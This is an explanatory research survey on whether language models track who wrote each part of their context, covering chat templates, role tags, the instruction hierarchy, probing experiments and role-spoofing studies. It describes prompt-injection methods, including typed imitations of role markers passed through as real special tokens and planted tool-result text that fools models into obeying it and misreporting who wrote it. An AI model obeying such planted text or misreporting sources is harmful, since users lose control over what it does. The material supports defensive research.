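# Do Language Models Track Who Wrote Each Part of Their Context?

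## How a conversation reaches a model, and what tracking its authors would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants are language models that companies have trained to continue a conversation, and agents are assistants that can also use tools, such as searching a mailbox or running a program. During one task, an agent takes in text by several authors: the developer who wrote its standing instructions, the user, the model itself in its earlier replies, and whoever wrote the web pages and emails that the tools bring back. All of this text arrives in one sequence, and the model has to work out from it who wrote what in order to treat a request from its user differently from the same words on a web page. Research on whether models do this is new. As late as June 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt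 Injection (and why you should study roles)*, found little work that studied the labels on messages in their own right.

### One conversation, seen twice

Suppose Priya uses an office assistant with access to her email, and she asks it when her flight to Lisbon leaves. Her screen shows her question, a note that the assistant searched her inbox, and the answer, 9:40 on Thursday. She does not see the full text of the airline's email or the developer's instructions to be brief and never send mail without her consent.

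The model receives a single string. It starts with a marker that opens a message, followed by the word "system", the developer's instructions and a marker that closes the message. Priya's question, the assistant's call to the search tool and the airline's email follow in the same format, labeled "user", "assistant" and "tool". The string ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there, and what it writes before the next closing marker is the answer Priya sees on her screen. Apart from its weights, the model has no memory of the conversation beyond this string. Ye and colleagues point out that if someone deletes a message from the string, then for the model that exchange never took place.

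A message's *role* is the source that the format assigns to it. The five roles that matter here are system, user, assistant, tool, and reasoning, which holds the intermediate steps that many models write before they reply. A message's *role tag* is the tokens that mark its role and boundaries. A *chat template* is the fixed rule that turns a structured list of messages into one tagged sequence.

Templates differ even between closely related models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One template puts instruction markers around each user message and has no marker that names the assistant, while the other puts the role's name before every message. According to the guide, either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template omits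 the final cue that opens an assistant message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a more elaborate format called Harmony, which also has a separate developer role, and states that the models do not work correctly without it.

### Why typing a marker should not work

If anyone could insert these markers by typing them, an attacker who controls a web page could close the tool message early, open a user message and write anything in it. Protection comes from the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Some numbers are reserved for *special tokens*, which by design only the chat template can insert. When the same characters appear inside a message, the tokenizer is supposed to break them into ordinary pieces. PyTorch,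 a machine-learning library, includes a tokenizer with a setting that encodes text resembling a special token as regular text.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, where the opening marker is twelve characters long. The model receives the marker as one number when it is encoded as a special token, but as six numbers when it is typed into a message and split. Both versions decode to the same text, so a person reading the logs cannot tell them apart.

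The protection depends on how the operator has set up the server. Zhan and colleagues report that when a marker is typed inside a tool result, vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes it to the model as the real special token. A standard tokenizer option prevents this, but only for tokens that the configuration declares special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, they found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves the markers around tool output unprotected. Below, "special token" means the protected kind, though some real deployments lack this protection.

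### What hangs on the role

Roles began as a formatting trick. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that a model would answer a question instead of adding another one. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that software inserts, and engineers later added the tool and reasoning roles as they needed them.

Developers have since used the tags to rank whose instructions a model should follow. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes this ranking, the *instruction hierarchy*, as a standard part of training for agents. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the developer over the user, and the user over a tool result. OpenAI's guide to Harmony, in the Chinese translation *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, gives the full order for gpt-oss, from highest to lowest: system,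 developer, user, assistant, tool. The model should use a tool result as information and give no authority to any instructions in it.

The user's place in this order matters most for agents, because people also give permission through the user role. The assistant may send the mail if Priya writes "yes, send it", but not if those words appear in the airline's email. In a *prompt injection* attack, text from a source with little authority gains the authority of a higher one, for example when an agent obeys an email that tells it to wire money. An agent that cannot tell the user's text from the email's has no sound basis for obeying one and ignoring the other.

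The hierarchy also depends on a tag, which some formats lack. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of contradictory instructions, one in the system message and one in the user message. They compared the results with a control that put both in the user message. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, using the system message made almost no difference. A plausible reason is that its chat template has no system role and folds the system text into the user's message.

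### Three senses of "author"

Later in the conversation, Priya pastes in an email from her colleague Dana that includes the line 'Omar told me, "cancel the Thursday booking"'. The *assigned author* of the last four words, the source that the role tag names, is the user. The *actual author* is Dana, who typed them. Omar is a *narrated speaker*, a person whom the message names or quotes. An assistant that cancels the booking because "the user asked for it" makes a mistake, even though it identifies the assigned author correctly.

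The chat template records only each message's assigned author. No token marks where Dana's text begins inside Priya's message, so the model has to infer from the wording which text Dana and Omar wrote.

The assigned author can also differ from the actual author in the model's own messages. Hugging Face documents prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. The developer's words then carry the assistant tag, although the model did not produce them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to assign tags in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message and observing what changes. They are therefore measuring the effect of the assigned author, and they defend this choice on the ground that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. That seems right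 for most purposes. Whether a model can also detect that it did not write a message under its own tag is a separate and harder question.

### Looking inside the model

To find out whether a model keeps a record of authorship, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a fixed code for the token and which every layer updates by addition. This running vector is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a scaling step, layer ℓ computes

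h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The residual stream at a position therefore contains everything that later layers can draw on there, though they may not use all of it. Attention weights show where information came from, but not what the model did with it.

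The word "cancel" therefore enters the network with the same code whether it appears in Priya's message or the airline's. Information about who wrote the word can reach it only through attention, from a role tag or other nearby words.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as "user" or "tool", from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the label, such as questions, which are more common in user messages than in tool results.

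*Steering* adds a chosen vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations in two conditions. If behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that this influence is not yet an explanation, since steering can disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

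In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from the first run into the second at chosen layers and positions, and checks whether the second run's output shifts toward the first's. If it does, those activations affect the output, but patching alone can't show what information they carry.

### Decodable, used, reportable

People who ask whether a model "knows" who wrote a message may mean any of three things. Authorship is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the model's activations. It is *used* if changing the model's internal record of authorship changes what the model does. It is *reportable* if the model, when asked who wrote the message, uses that record to answer correctly. People regularly mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

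A probe can decode information from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits the clearest early demonstration to amnesic probing, a method that removes the information a probe has found from the activations and then measures the model's behaviour. A probe's performance turned out to be a poor guide to how much the behaviour depended on that information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate.

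Balp-Straffon and colleagues have a result that concerns roles, unlike the previous two. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could predict from the activations whether the model would obey the system message or the user when they conflicted. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, but a classifier given only which instructions and phrasings were used already reached 0.80. The team then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53.0%. So steering could change which instruction the model obeyed, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which directions would do it.

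A model can also use information that probes mostly fail to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the count, although probes could read little of the count from those activations. A probe's failure to find who wrote each part of the context is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't track it.

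A model's behaviour also does not establish what the record contains. Earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe that the model may have misread the role or may have read it correctly and disregarded it, and these two problems would need quite different remedies.

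A model can use information without being able to report it. Ye and colleagues report that many models deny having reasoned before a reply, even though the reasoning is in the context and shapes the reply. Li and colleagues tested the internal mark and the explicit answer separately, and found six models that mark their own messages internally but do not recognise them when asked.

A model's correct answer about who wrote a text need not reflect what drives its actions. Edelman and colleagues fooled two models into treating text planted in tool results as a user's request, and asked them who had sent it. At first, a model named the wrong source exactly when the planted text had fooled it. The researchers then added an instruction to the planted text to say, if asked, that the whole message came from a tool. The text still fooled both models, but one of them, Gemma 4 31B, now named the correct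 source almost every time, only because the text had told it to.

### A simple rule that would be enough

A token's assigned author is easy to determine. It is the role named directly after the most recent special token that opens a message. Text inside a message can't change this, provided the tokenizer encodes typed imitations of special tokens as ordinary text.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer, and a residual stream of only 12 numbers can carry out this rule. At every token of a reply, it must classify the message before the reply as coming from the user or from a tool. In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it, so the representation of a role word records whether a real opening marker precedes it. The second layer selects the most recent "user" or "tool" that directly follows a real marker, and the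 model outputs a positive score for user and a negative one for tool. With suitable weights, the sign is correct in every conversation up to a chosen length, whatever an attacker writes inside the messages.

So current models, which are vastly larger, have ample capacity for the rule, but the same proof gives a reason to doubt that training leads them to it. A number in the construction, η, sets how much an imitation marker counts as a real one. At η = 0 the model follows the correct rule, and at η = 1 an attacker can fool it with a typed marker. The two settings produce exactly the same activations and scores on any conversation that contains no imitations. Training on ordinary conversations therefore doesn't favor either setting over the other, or over a cruder habit such as guessing the role from the style of the text, so long as the guess is usually right. We can find out which of these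 models have learned only by measuring trained models.

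## Reading a role from the model's activations

A linear probe can be trained on a large set of ordinary chats to predict each token's role from its activation. It would probably score very well, but the score would reveal little about what role tags do inside the model, because the tag and the style of the text nearly always agree in ordinary chats. Users make requests, the model's reasoning analyses them, and tool results are often structured data. The activations reflect these differences in wording as well as any trace of the tag, so the probe would learn both.

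Probes for prompt injection have had similar problems. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe cases where the length or position of the text could explain a high score. Other probes had learned to recognise which dataset an example came from, and did much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on.

### The same text under five tags

Ye and colleagues built training data in which style cannot predict the tag. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two large training datasets for language models, and avoided text written as instructions. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different role tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool), for a total of 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. Because the words are the same in every copy, only the tag can account for a systematic difference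 in the activations.

The wrapping takes some care because a role tag often has more than one marker. In gpt-oss, reasoning and final replies both begin with the word "assistant", and a channel name, "analysis" or "final", tells them apart. The tag includes all of these tokens. Other models put the reasoning inside the assistant's message, before the reply. To imitate a reply in that format, the team placed the passage after random filler reasoning of varying length, so that the probe could not rely on the distance from the reasoning marker. They also began the other copies with matching filler to keep positions comparable.

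At each layer they then trained a multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier that divides a total probability of one among several classes. For a token with activation h, the probability of role r is

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s).

Training sets a vector w_r and a number b_r for each role, and the sum runs over all the probe's roles. The probe's inputs are activations from content tokens only, not tag tokens, so any information about a tag has to come from its effect on the activations of later tokens. *CoTness*, from "chain of thought", is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role given a token's activation, P(reasoning | h). *Userness*, *Toolness*, *Systemness* and *Assistantness* are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from a middle layer.

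The percentages for the roles in the formula add up to 100%, and there is no option for "none of these". A high CoTness therefore means that an activation looks more like tagged reasoning than like the other roles, even if it does not look much like any of them. The percentages below are averages over tokens, so 85% CoTness is the average score per token, not the share of tokens that the probe labelled as reasoning.

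Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it predicted the tag on held-out passages and also identified the roles in real conversations, although its training data contained no dialogue. The check on real conversations guards against probes that learned a quirk of the artificial data. It can't show whether a probe responds to tags or to style, because tags and style match again in a correctly tagged conversation.

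### One conversation with its tags removed, then falsified

To separate the effect of tags from that of style, the team used gpt-oss-20b and a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which contained two user questions and the model's reasoning and reply for each. They ran three versions with identical wording through the model, one with correct tags, one with no tags, and one with user tags around the whole conversation. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

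| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the probe separates the roles, and the user's and assistant's tokens average only 3% and 5% CoTness. Removing the tags barely changes the scores, even though the probe learned only from differences that tags produce. Tagging everything as user text also barely changes them, and the reasoning then has 2% Userness and the replies 1%.

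Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. A reasoning tag shifts the activations of neutral text in the direction that the probe's weights pick out. Text that opens with "The user wants" shifts the activations in the same direction without any tag, and the shift is large enough that a contrary tag does not cancel it.

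Training could teach the probe to ignore only the styles in its training passages. If one of those styles had swayed it toward a particular role, it would have been wrong about four of the five copies of the passage. But web pages rarely contain anything like a model's reasoning, so the probe's response to that style must come from the way the model arranges its activations. Coincidence is unlikely, because it could just as easily have pushed reasoning toward the tool role, whereas all three kinds of text scored highest on their own roles.

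The example is favourable, however. It is a single conversation, and Ye and colleagues note in their online write-up that gpt-oss-20b has especially good linear separation for all roles. Every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer had a reasoning role that a linear probe could pick out.

### User messages inside a tool result

For agents, the most important distinction is between the user and a tool. Ye and colleagues tested it on four models with 200 conversations from OpenAssistant and ToxicChat, two public collections of chats. They kept the human messages and had each model write new replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's own style. Then they compared correctly tagged conversations with versions that put everything inside tool tags. If the readout followed the tags, Userness in the second version should have dropped to about zero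 and Toolness should have risen to about 100%.

| Model | Userness under user tag | Toolness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag moved the scores slightly in the right direction in every model. Userness fell by 3 points in gpt-oss-120b and by 12 in gpt-oss-20b, with the other two models in between. The models' own replies still scored 85.1% to 97.6% on Assistantness under the tool tag. Ye and colleagues put the score for guessing at about 33%, which suggests that these probes chose among three roles. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from the tomato conversation.

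The pattern appears in the early layers and persists through the deeper ones. When the team removed the tags, the scores often fell between those for the correct tag and those for the false tag. This is consistent with style shifting the activation a lot and the tag shifting it a little.

These numbers do not by themselves show that the models made a mistake. In this test, users wrote the user-style text and the model wrote the replies, so the readout followed the actual author where the tag named a different source. A tool can return a customer-service chat, and a model that summarises it has to distinguish the customer's lines from the rest. It would be a mistake if the model failed to track that the whole chat is a tool result. A probe that must divide 100% among the roles is badly suited to detecting a model that tracks both facts, because a high Userness forces Toolness down.

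### System text and position

Chat formats put the system message at the start of the context, so position is a cue to the system role, just as style is a cue to the other roles. To test whether position or the tag matters more, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from the same two collections, removed all tags and shuffled the turns. They then inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token position 100.

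The untagged chat at the start of these sequences scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score then fell almost steadily with position. It did not recover at the real system prompt, whose tokens averaged about 5%, much like the untagged ones just before them. Systemness also fell quickly when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start. The probe's training data can't explain this decline, because the passages had occupied the same positions under every tag. Ye and colleagues suggest that the decline explains the older puzzle of why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, since the model no longer represents their later parts as system text.

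The experiment covers one model and places the system prompt in the middle of scrambled, untagged chat, where it would not normally appear. It shows that a system tag cannot produce high Systemness there, but it is still unclear how much the tag contributes at the start, where tag and position agree. Li and colleagues found a compatible result in another model, Qwen3.8-27B. They compared activations for the same message with a user tag and with a system tag, and the difference shrank by half from the first third of the message to the last.

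### Instruction or data

Role tags also don't mark whether a passage is an instruction to follow or data to work on. When Priya pastes Dana's email into her own message, the whole email carries the user tag. But if Priya only wants a summary, the model should report any command in the email, not carry it out. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a record of this distinction in the model's activations. They call it "source role", though it refers to how a passage should be used in the task, not who wrote it.

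Their prompts use the same command in two ways. It is an instruction in "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and data in "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". Both prompts are user messages, so there is no difference in chat role for a probe to detect.

A probe could use quotation marks as a shortcut, because writers often put them around data and leave them off instructions. Yu and colleagues therefore varied quotation marks independently of whether a command was an instruction or data. Each command appears in both roles, with and without quotation marks. With 60 commands and six families of paraphrases, this makes 60 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 prompts per model. They used Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained the probe on the residual stream at the last token before the model's response, not on the command itself.

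They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random instruction higher than a random piece of data, so guessing would score 0.5. On commands absent from the training data, the probe reached 0.962 for Qwen and 0.955 for Llama. The strictest test reversed the relation between role and quotation marks found in the training prompts, so a probe that relied on quotation marks should have failed. The probe still reached 0.924 for Qwen and 0.918 for Llama. A classifier given seven surface features, including length, position, punctuation and quotation format, scored 0.508 on the same test.

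Layout therefore does not explain the result, but wording might, because the surface classifier's input did not include the words. "Execute" and "summarize" also determine what the model does next, and the activations just before its response may well reflect that action. The probe does not depend on exact phrases, since AUROC was still 0.951 and 0.943 on a family of paraphrases left out of its training data. But it may still be detecting that the model is about to summarize something, rather than that a passage is data.

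A further experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B supports distinguishing a passage's standing, as instruction or data, from its origin. Yu and colleagues built 120 examples that varied both the passage's standing and which of three external channels it came through. A classifier identified the channel with 98.5% accuracy. The team then removed the directions that carried channel information from the activations, and the AUROC for instruction versus data fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. The direction separating instructions from data was nearly perpendicular to the removed directions, at 81.2°, so only about 2% of its squared length lay in the subspace they span (cos²(81.2°) ≈ 0.023). In the base version of Qwen, before instruction tuning, the AUROC after the same removal was 0.887, so the distinction does not seem to depend on that tuning.

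*ASIDE* (2025) describes an earlier probe for telling instructions from data, which reads the activations at the tokens themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary fine-tuning, the probe could not reliably separate the two until after several layers. This fits how transformers work, since attention first has to bring in the context that distinguishes them.

### How much a linear readout can show

The role probes show that a linear classifier can detect the effect of tags on the activations, and that style shifts the same classifier's output, usually more than a tag does. Ye and colleagues also claim that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal space, which is more than their probes can show. They hint at this limit in a footnote, where they write that tags and style map to the same feature "up to overlapping linear projections".

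A small example shows why the qualification matters. Suppose that a probe measures an activation along the direction (1, 0, 0), that a tag shifts the activation by (1, 3, 0), and that a style shifts it by (4, 0, 5). The tag raises the probe's score by 1 and the style raises it by 4. Yet the two shifts point in very different directions, with a cosine of only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Only the tag changes the second coordinate, and although the probe does not measure that change, later layers could still use it.

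The results above do not settle whether real models keep such a trace. One test would be to put user-style and reasoning-style text under every tag, much as Yu and colleagues varied role and quotation marks independently, and train a new probe to recover the tag. If that probe failed, the case that models lose the boundary would be much stronger.

The direction a probe finds also depends on how researchers fit it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey the system message or the user. At their best layers, the methods reached balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. But the directions they found had little in common. The average cosine similarities for the three pairs of methods were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, ignoring sign. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the one direction in which a model stores something.

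Independent work with different training data supports the main finding. Edelman and colleagues filled entire conversations with random tokens, so that no message had any style, and trained probes to separate tool content from user and assistant content. These conversations change role repeatedly, so the probe has to track the most recent tag. In the data of Ye and colleagues, each sequence is essentially one wrapped passage, so a probe never has to follow a change of speaker. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes trained on random conversations still assigned parts of a tool result to another role when it contained a convincing imitation of a user message. The imitations included typed copies of role markers as well as user-like wording, so these errors can't be attributed to style alone. They do show again that a probe trained only on genuine tags also responds to forgeries. Edelman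 and colleagues also rebuilt the single-passage probes, trying more than 100 configurations per model, and consider them inconsistent by comparison.

The evidence comes from moderate-sized models with open weights, which outside researchers need to read activations. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and left larger models to future work. Edelman and colleagues have since built role probes for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and Gupta and Tembey have built them for models with 26 to 35 billion. The main instruction-versus-data results come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

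All of these probes also rely on the assumption that a role corresponds to a direction in the activations. They would miss roles stored in a form that no weighted sum could recover. Ye and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that real tags, imitated style and plain statements such as "this text is from the user" all change the same readout, and that the readout's value predicts whether an attack will succeed. This is good evidence that the readout captures something stable in the model, but the model could also keep a separate record of the tags that a linear probe trained on neutral text would not detect.

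## Which cues decide who the model thinks is speaking

A simpler test than a role probe is to set up a conversation in which the cues disagree, then ask the model who sent a message. This test also works on closed models. The model can use four kinds of cue: the content and style of the text, the markers and role names around it, its position in the context, and any label written in plain words.

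### Asking the model who sent a message

Edelman and colleagues call their version of this test "Who Said What". They put a whole conversation in the context and pick a snippet of a few tokens that occurs only once. They then add a final user message asking whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result, and compare the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

One set of conversations has misleading content. The researchers take several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation and paste their contents into a single message with one genuine tag. They then ask about a passage from the middle that originally came from a different role. A tool result may therefore contain a sentence in a user's style, with nothing around it to suggest a change of speaker. The correct answer is still the role marked by the special tokens, even though the wording suggests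 a different one.

The other set has misleading structure. Every message is filled with random web text, so the sender can't be inferred from the content. The researchers surround some of this text with ordinary characters that resemble message markers and role names. They try several styles of imitation on each model and report the most effective one.

The models relied on different mixtures of cues. Imitated structure fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitated structure. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models rarely use the correct rule, which would have avoided both kinds of mistake.

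The two error rates are not quite comparable, because the one for structure comes from the best of several attempts. The results also changed with the wording of the question. Edelman and colleagues therefore play down an apparent trade-off, in which models less affected by one kind of cue are more affected by the other, and they do not claim that a model uses the same mixture of cues in every context. The test also covers only what a model can report, not what it uses.

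### Content and style

Content is a tempting cue because in ordinary conversations it is nearly always right. Edelman and colleagues work out how a transformer could use it. Suppose that users draw their words from a distribution D_u and tools from a distribution D_t. Each token x then gets the score

ℓ(x) = log( D_u(x) / D_t(x) ).

A word four times as common in user messages as in tool results scores log 4, or about 1.39, and a word more typical of tools has a negative score. The average score of a message is positive in expectation if a user wrote it and negative if a tool did, as long as the two distributions differ at all. When the model attends mostly to the message in question, the chance of getting the wrong sign is at most

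exp( −n μ² / (8M²) ),

where n is the effective number of tokens in the average, μ is the expected evidence per token and M is the largest score, ignoring sign, that any token can have. With μ = 1 and M = 2, 200 tokens bring the bound down to about 0.2%. The proof treats tokens as independent, which they are not in real text, but it shows how a model could do very well without looking at a single tag.

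The kind of task a message sets can also serve as a content cue. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system message sets a task and the user message contains the material for it. In one example, the task is to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user message is "What if humans could live forever?", and the right output is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

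Fine-tuning taught the model which kinds of task to carry out, whichever message they appeared in. Its success rate against one set of attacks that try to extract the system prompt rose from 10% to 90%, but when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs stayed largely the same. The model would follow a user's request for a grammar check, for instance, because grammar checks resembled the system tasks in its training data.

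In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built to teach the instruction hierarchy. They tested it with system messages that restricted what the assistant may do, and added a sentence telling it to ignore the restrictions, either in the system message or in the user message. A model that tracks roles should disregard this sentence in a user message but take it into account in the system message, because developers may lift their own restrictions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training had made the model less sensitive to the role and more sensitive to a suspicious phrase. This change would have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that puts attacks only in user messages.

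### From content to structure in a small model

Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations and followed this kind of learning stage by stage. The messages consist of random tokens, but the token frequencies differ between user messages, tool results, assistant replies to a user and assistant replies to a tool. To predict the next token of a reply, the model has to classify the previous message as coming from a user or a tool. The researchers infer this classification from which of the two reply distributions the model's prediction is closer to.

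The stages imitate the training of a real chat model:

- **Pretraining** (500 steps). In 90% of the conversations, messages run together without any markers. The other 10% have markers and role names made of ordinary tokens, much like transcripts on the web. Special tokens never occur.
- **Instruction tuning** (200 steps). Special tokens now mark every message, and the model learns only from the assistant's replies. Content and tags always agree.
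- **Adversarial training** (400 steps). In half of the conversations, some user messages or tool results have content typical of the other role, while the assistant's replies still follow the tags.

The researchers then tested the model on conversations with misleading content, imitated markers, or both. The table compares the results with what the correct rule would produce.

| | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitated structure | Both |
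|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| After adversarial training | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Correct rule | correct | correct | correct | correct |

After instruction tuning, the model attends almost entirely to nearby content, and it resists imitated markers only because it ignores structure. After adversarial training, it attends to the most recent role name that appears to open a message, whether that name follows a special token or an imitation of one. Misleading content alone then no longer works, but an attack that combines it with imitated markers works almost as well as before. Three-layer models behaved similarly.

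Adversarial training penalises the model for relying on content, so it learns to rely on structure instead. But no training stage penalises it for accepting an imitated marker, because markers made of ordinary tokens are accurate in pretraining and absent from the later stages. The design of the toy data therefore favours a model that accepts imitated markers. The design still seems fair, since pretraining text for real models also contains many genuine transcripts and few forged ones.

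Edelman and colleagues checked the result on Qwen3.5-27B. They used questions from Who Said What to fine-tune one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitated structure. The table gives each version's accuracy on conversations whose particular tricks were not in its training.

| Version | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitation of Qwen's own markers | Other imitated markers |
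|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against misleading content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Trained against imitated structure | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original model did much worse than guessing on every misleading conversation. Each kind of training completely fixed the weakness it targeted. The copy trained on imitated markers was also not fooled by marker styles it had never seen, including Qwen's own, so it had learned more than a list of specific strings. But misleading content still fooled it every time, so it had not learned to find the latest special token and read the role after it. Because the fine-tuning used questions about authorship, the results do not show whether the copies would also act differently as agents.

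### What a genuine tag adds

A genuine tag can matter a good deal when the other cues are balanced. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, built conversations in which the user and the assistant contradict each other about something arbitrary. The user might say that x is 12 and the assistant that x is 40, and the model then has to give the value of x. Half of the conversations end with the user's value and half with the assistant's, so a preference for earlier or later text cancels out. The score is

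bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant),

where N_user and N_assistant count the answers that match each side. It runs from −1, always the assistant's value, to 1, always the user's.

Pan and colleagues tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they gave the user's value in about nine out of ten answers that matched either side. Anthropic's Claude 4 models and OpenAI's GPT-5 showed little or no bias. Among the open-weight models, those that had only learned to continue text showed no clear preference, instruction-tuned versions favoured the user, and reasoning models favoured the user only weakly.

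In two small models, further fine-tuning on human preferences between replies increased the bias toward the user, while fine-tuning on written-out reasoning reduced it. A few hundred steps of training on the conflicting conversations could shift the bias in either direction. In the version published a year later, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that the shift carried over to debates about philosophy, facts and policy. They suggest that the bias comes from differences in the training data that accompanies each role tag.

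A model with a strong bias in this test must somehow distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's and treat them differently. A model with a score of zero may fail to distinguish them, or it may distinguish them but give both sides equal weight. The lower scores of newer models therefore do not show that they track authorship less well.

The source can also affect how much a model relies on its own first guess. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a model works on a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15 and receives a suggested answer, say 137 instead of the correct 127. Kawada and Kellis describe its choice between a suggested answer v and an alternative y as

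log( p(v) / p(y) ) = w · log( q(v) / q(y) ) + effect of the suggestion.

Here q is the model's probability for an answer before the suggestion, p is its probability afterwards, and w is the weight it gives its earlier view. An ideal reasoner would keep its earlier view at full weight (w = 1) and add the new evidence to it. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was higher when the suggested value came in a sentence from the user than when it came as a tool's observation.

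### Position

After Wang and colleagues removed a shortcut based on task type from their fine-tuned Llama model, they found another based on position. They had removed the first by adding training examples with the system and user contents swapped, which raised the model's success rate against another set of prompt-extraction attacks from 33% to 96%. They then put harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message. In one test, the first few sentences lowered the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Placing the sentences after the main instruction did much less damage.

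The added sentences changed both the meaning of the system message and the position of the instruction. To isolate position, Wang and colleagues inserted empty tokens instead. In a separate test, they left the text alone and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that give a transformer each token's place in the sequence. In both cases, the farther the main instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as a system instruction. The model had learned to give special authority to the opening of the context, which had always contained the main instruction during training. Systemness also fades with position in gpt-oss-20b, although that model was trained very differently.

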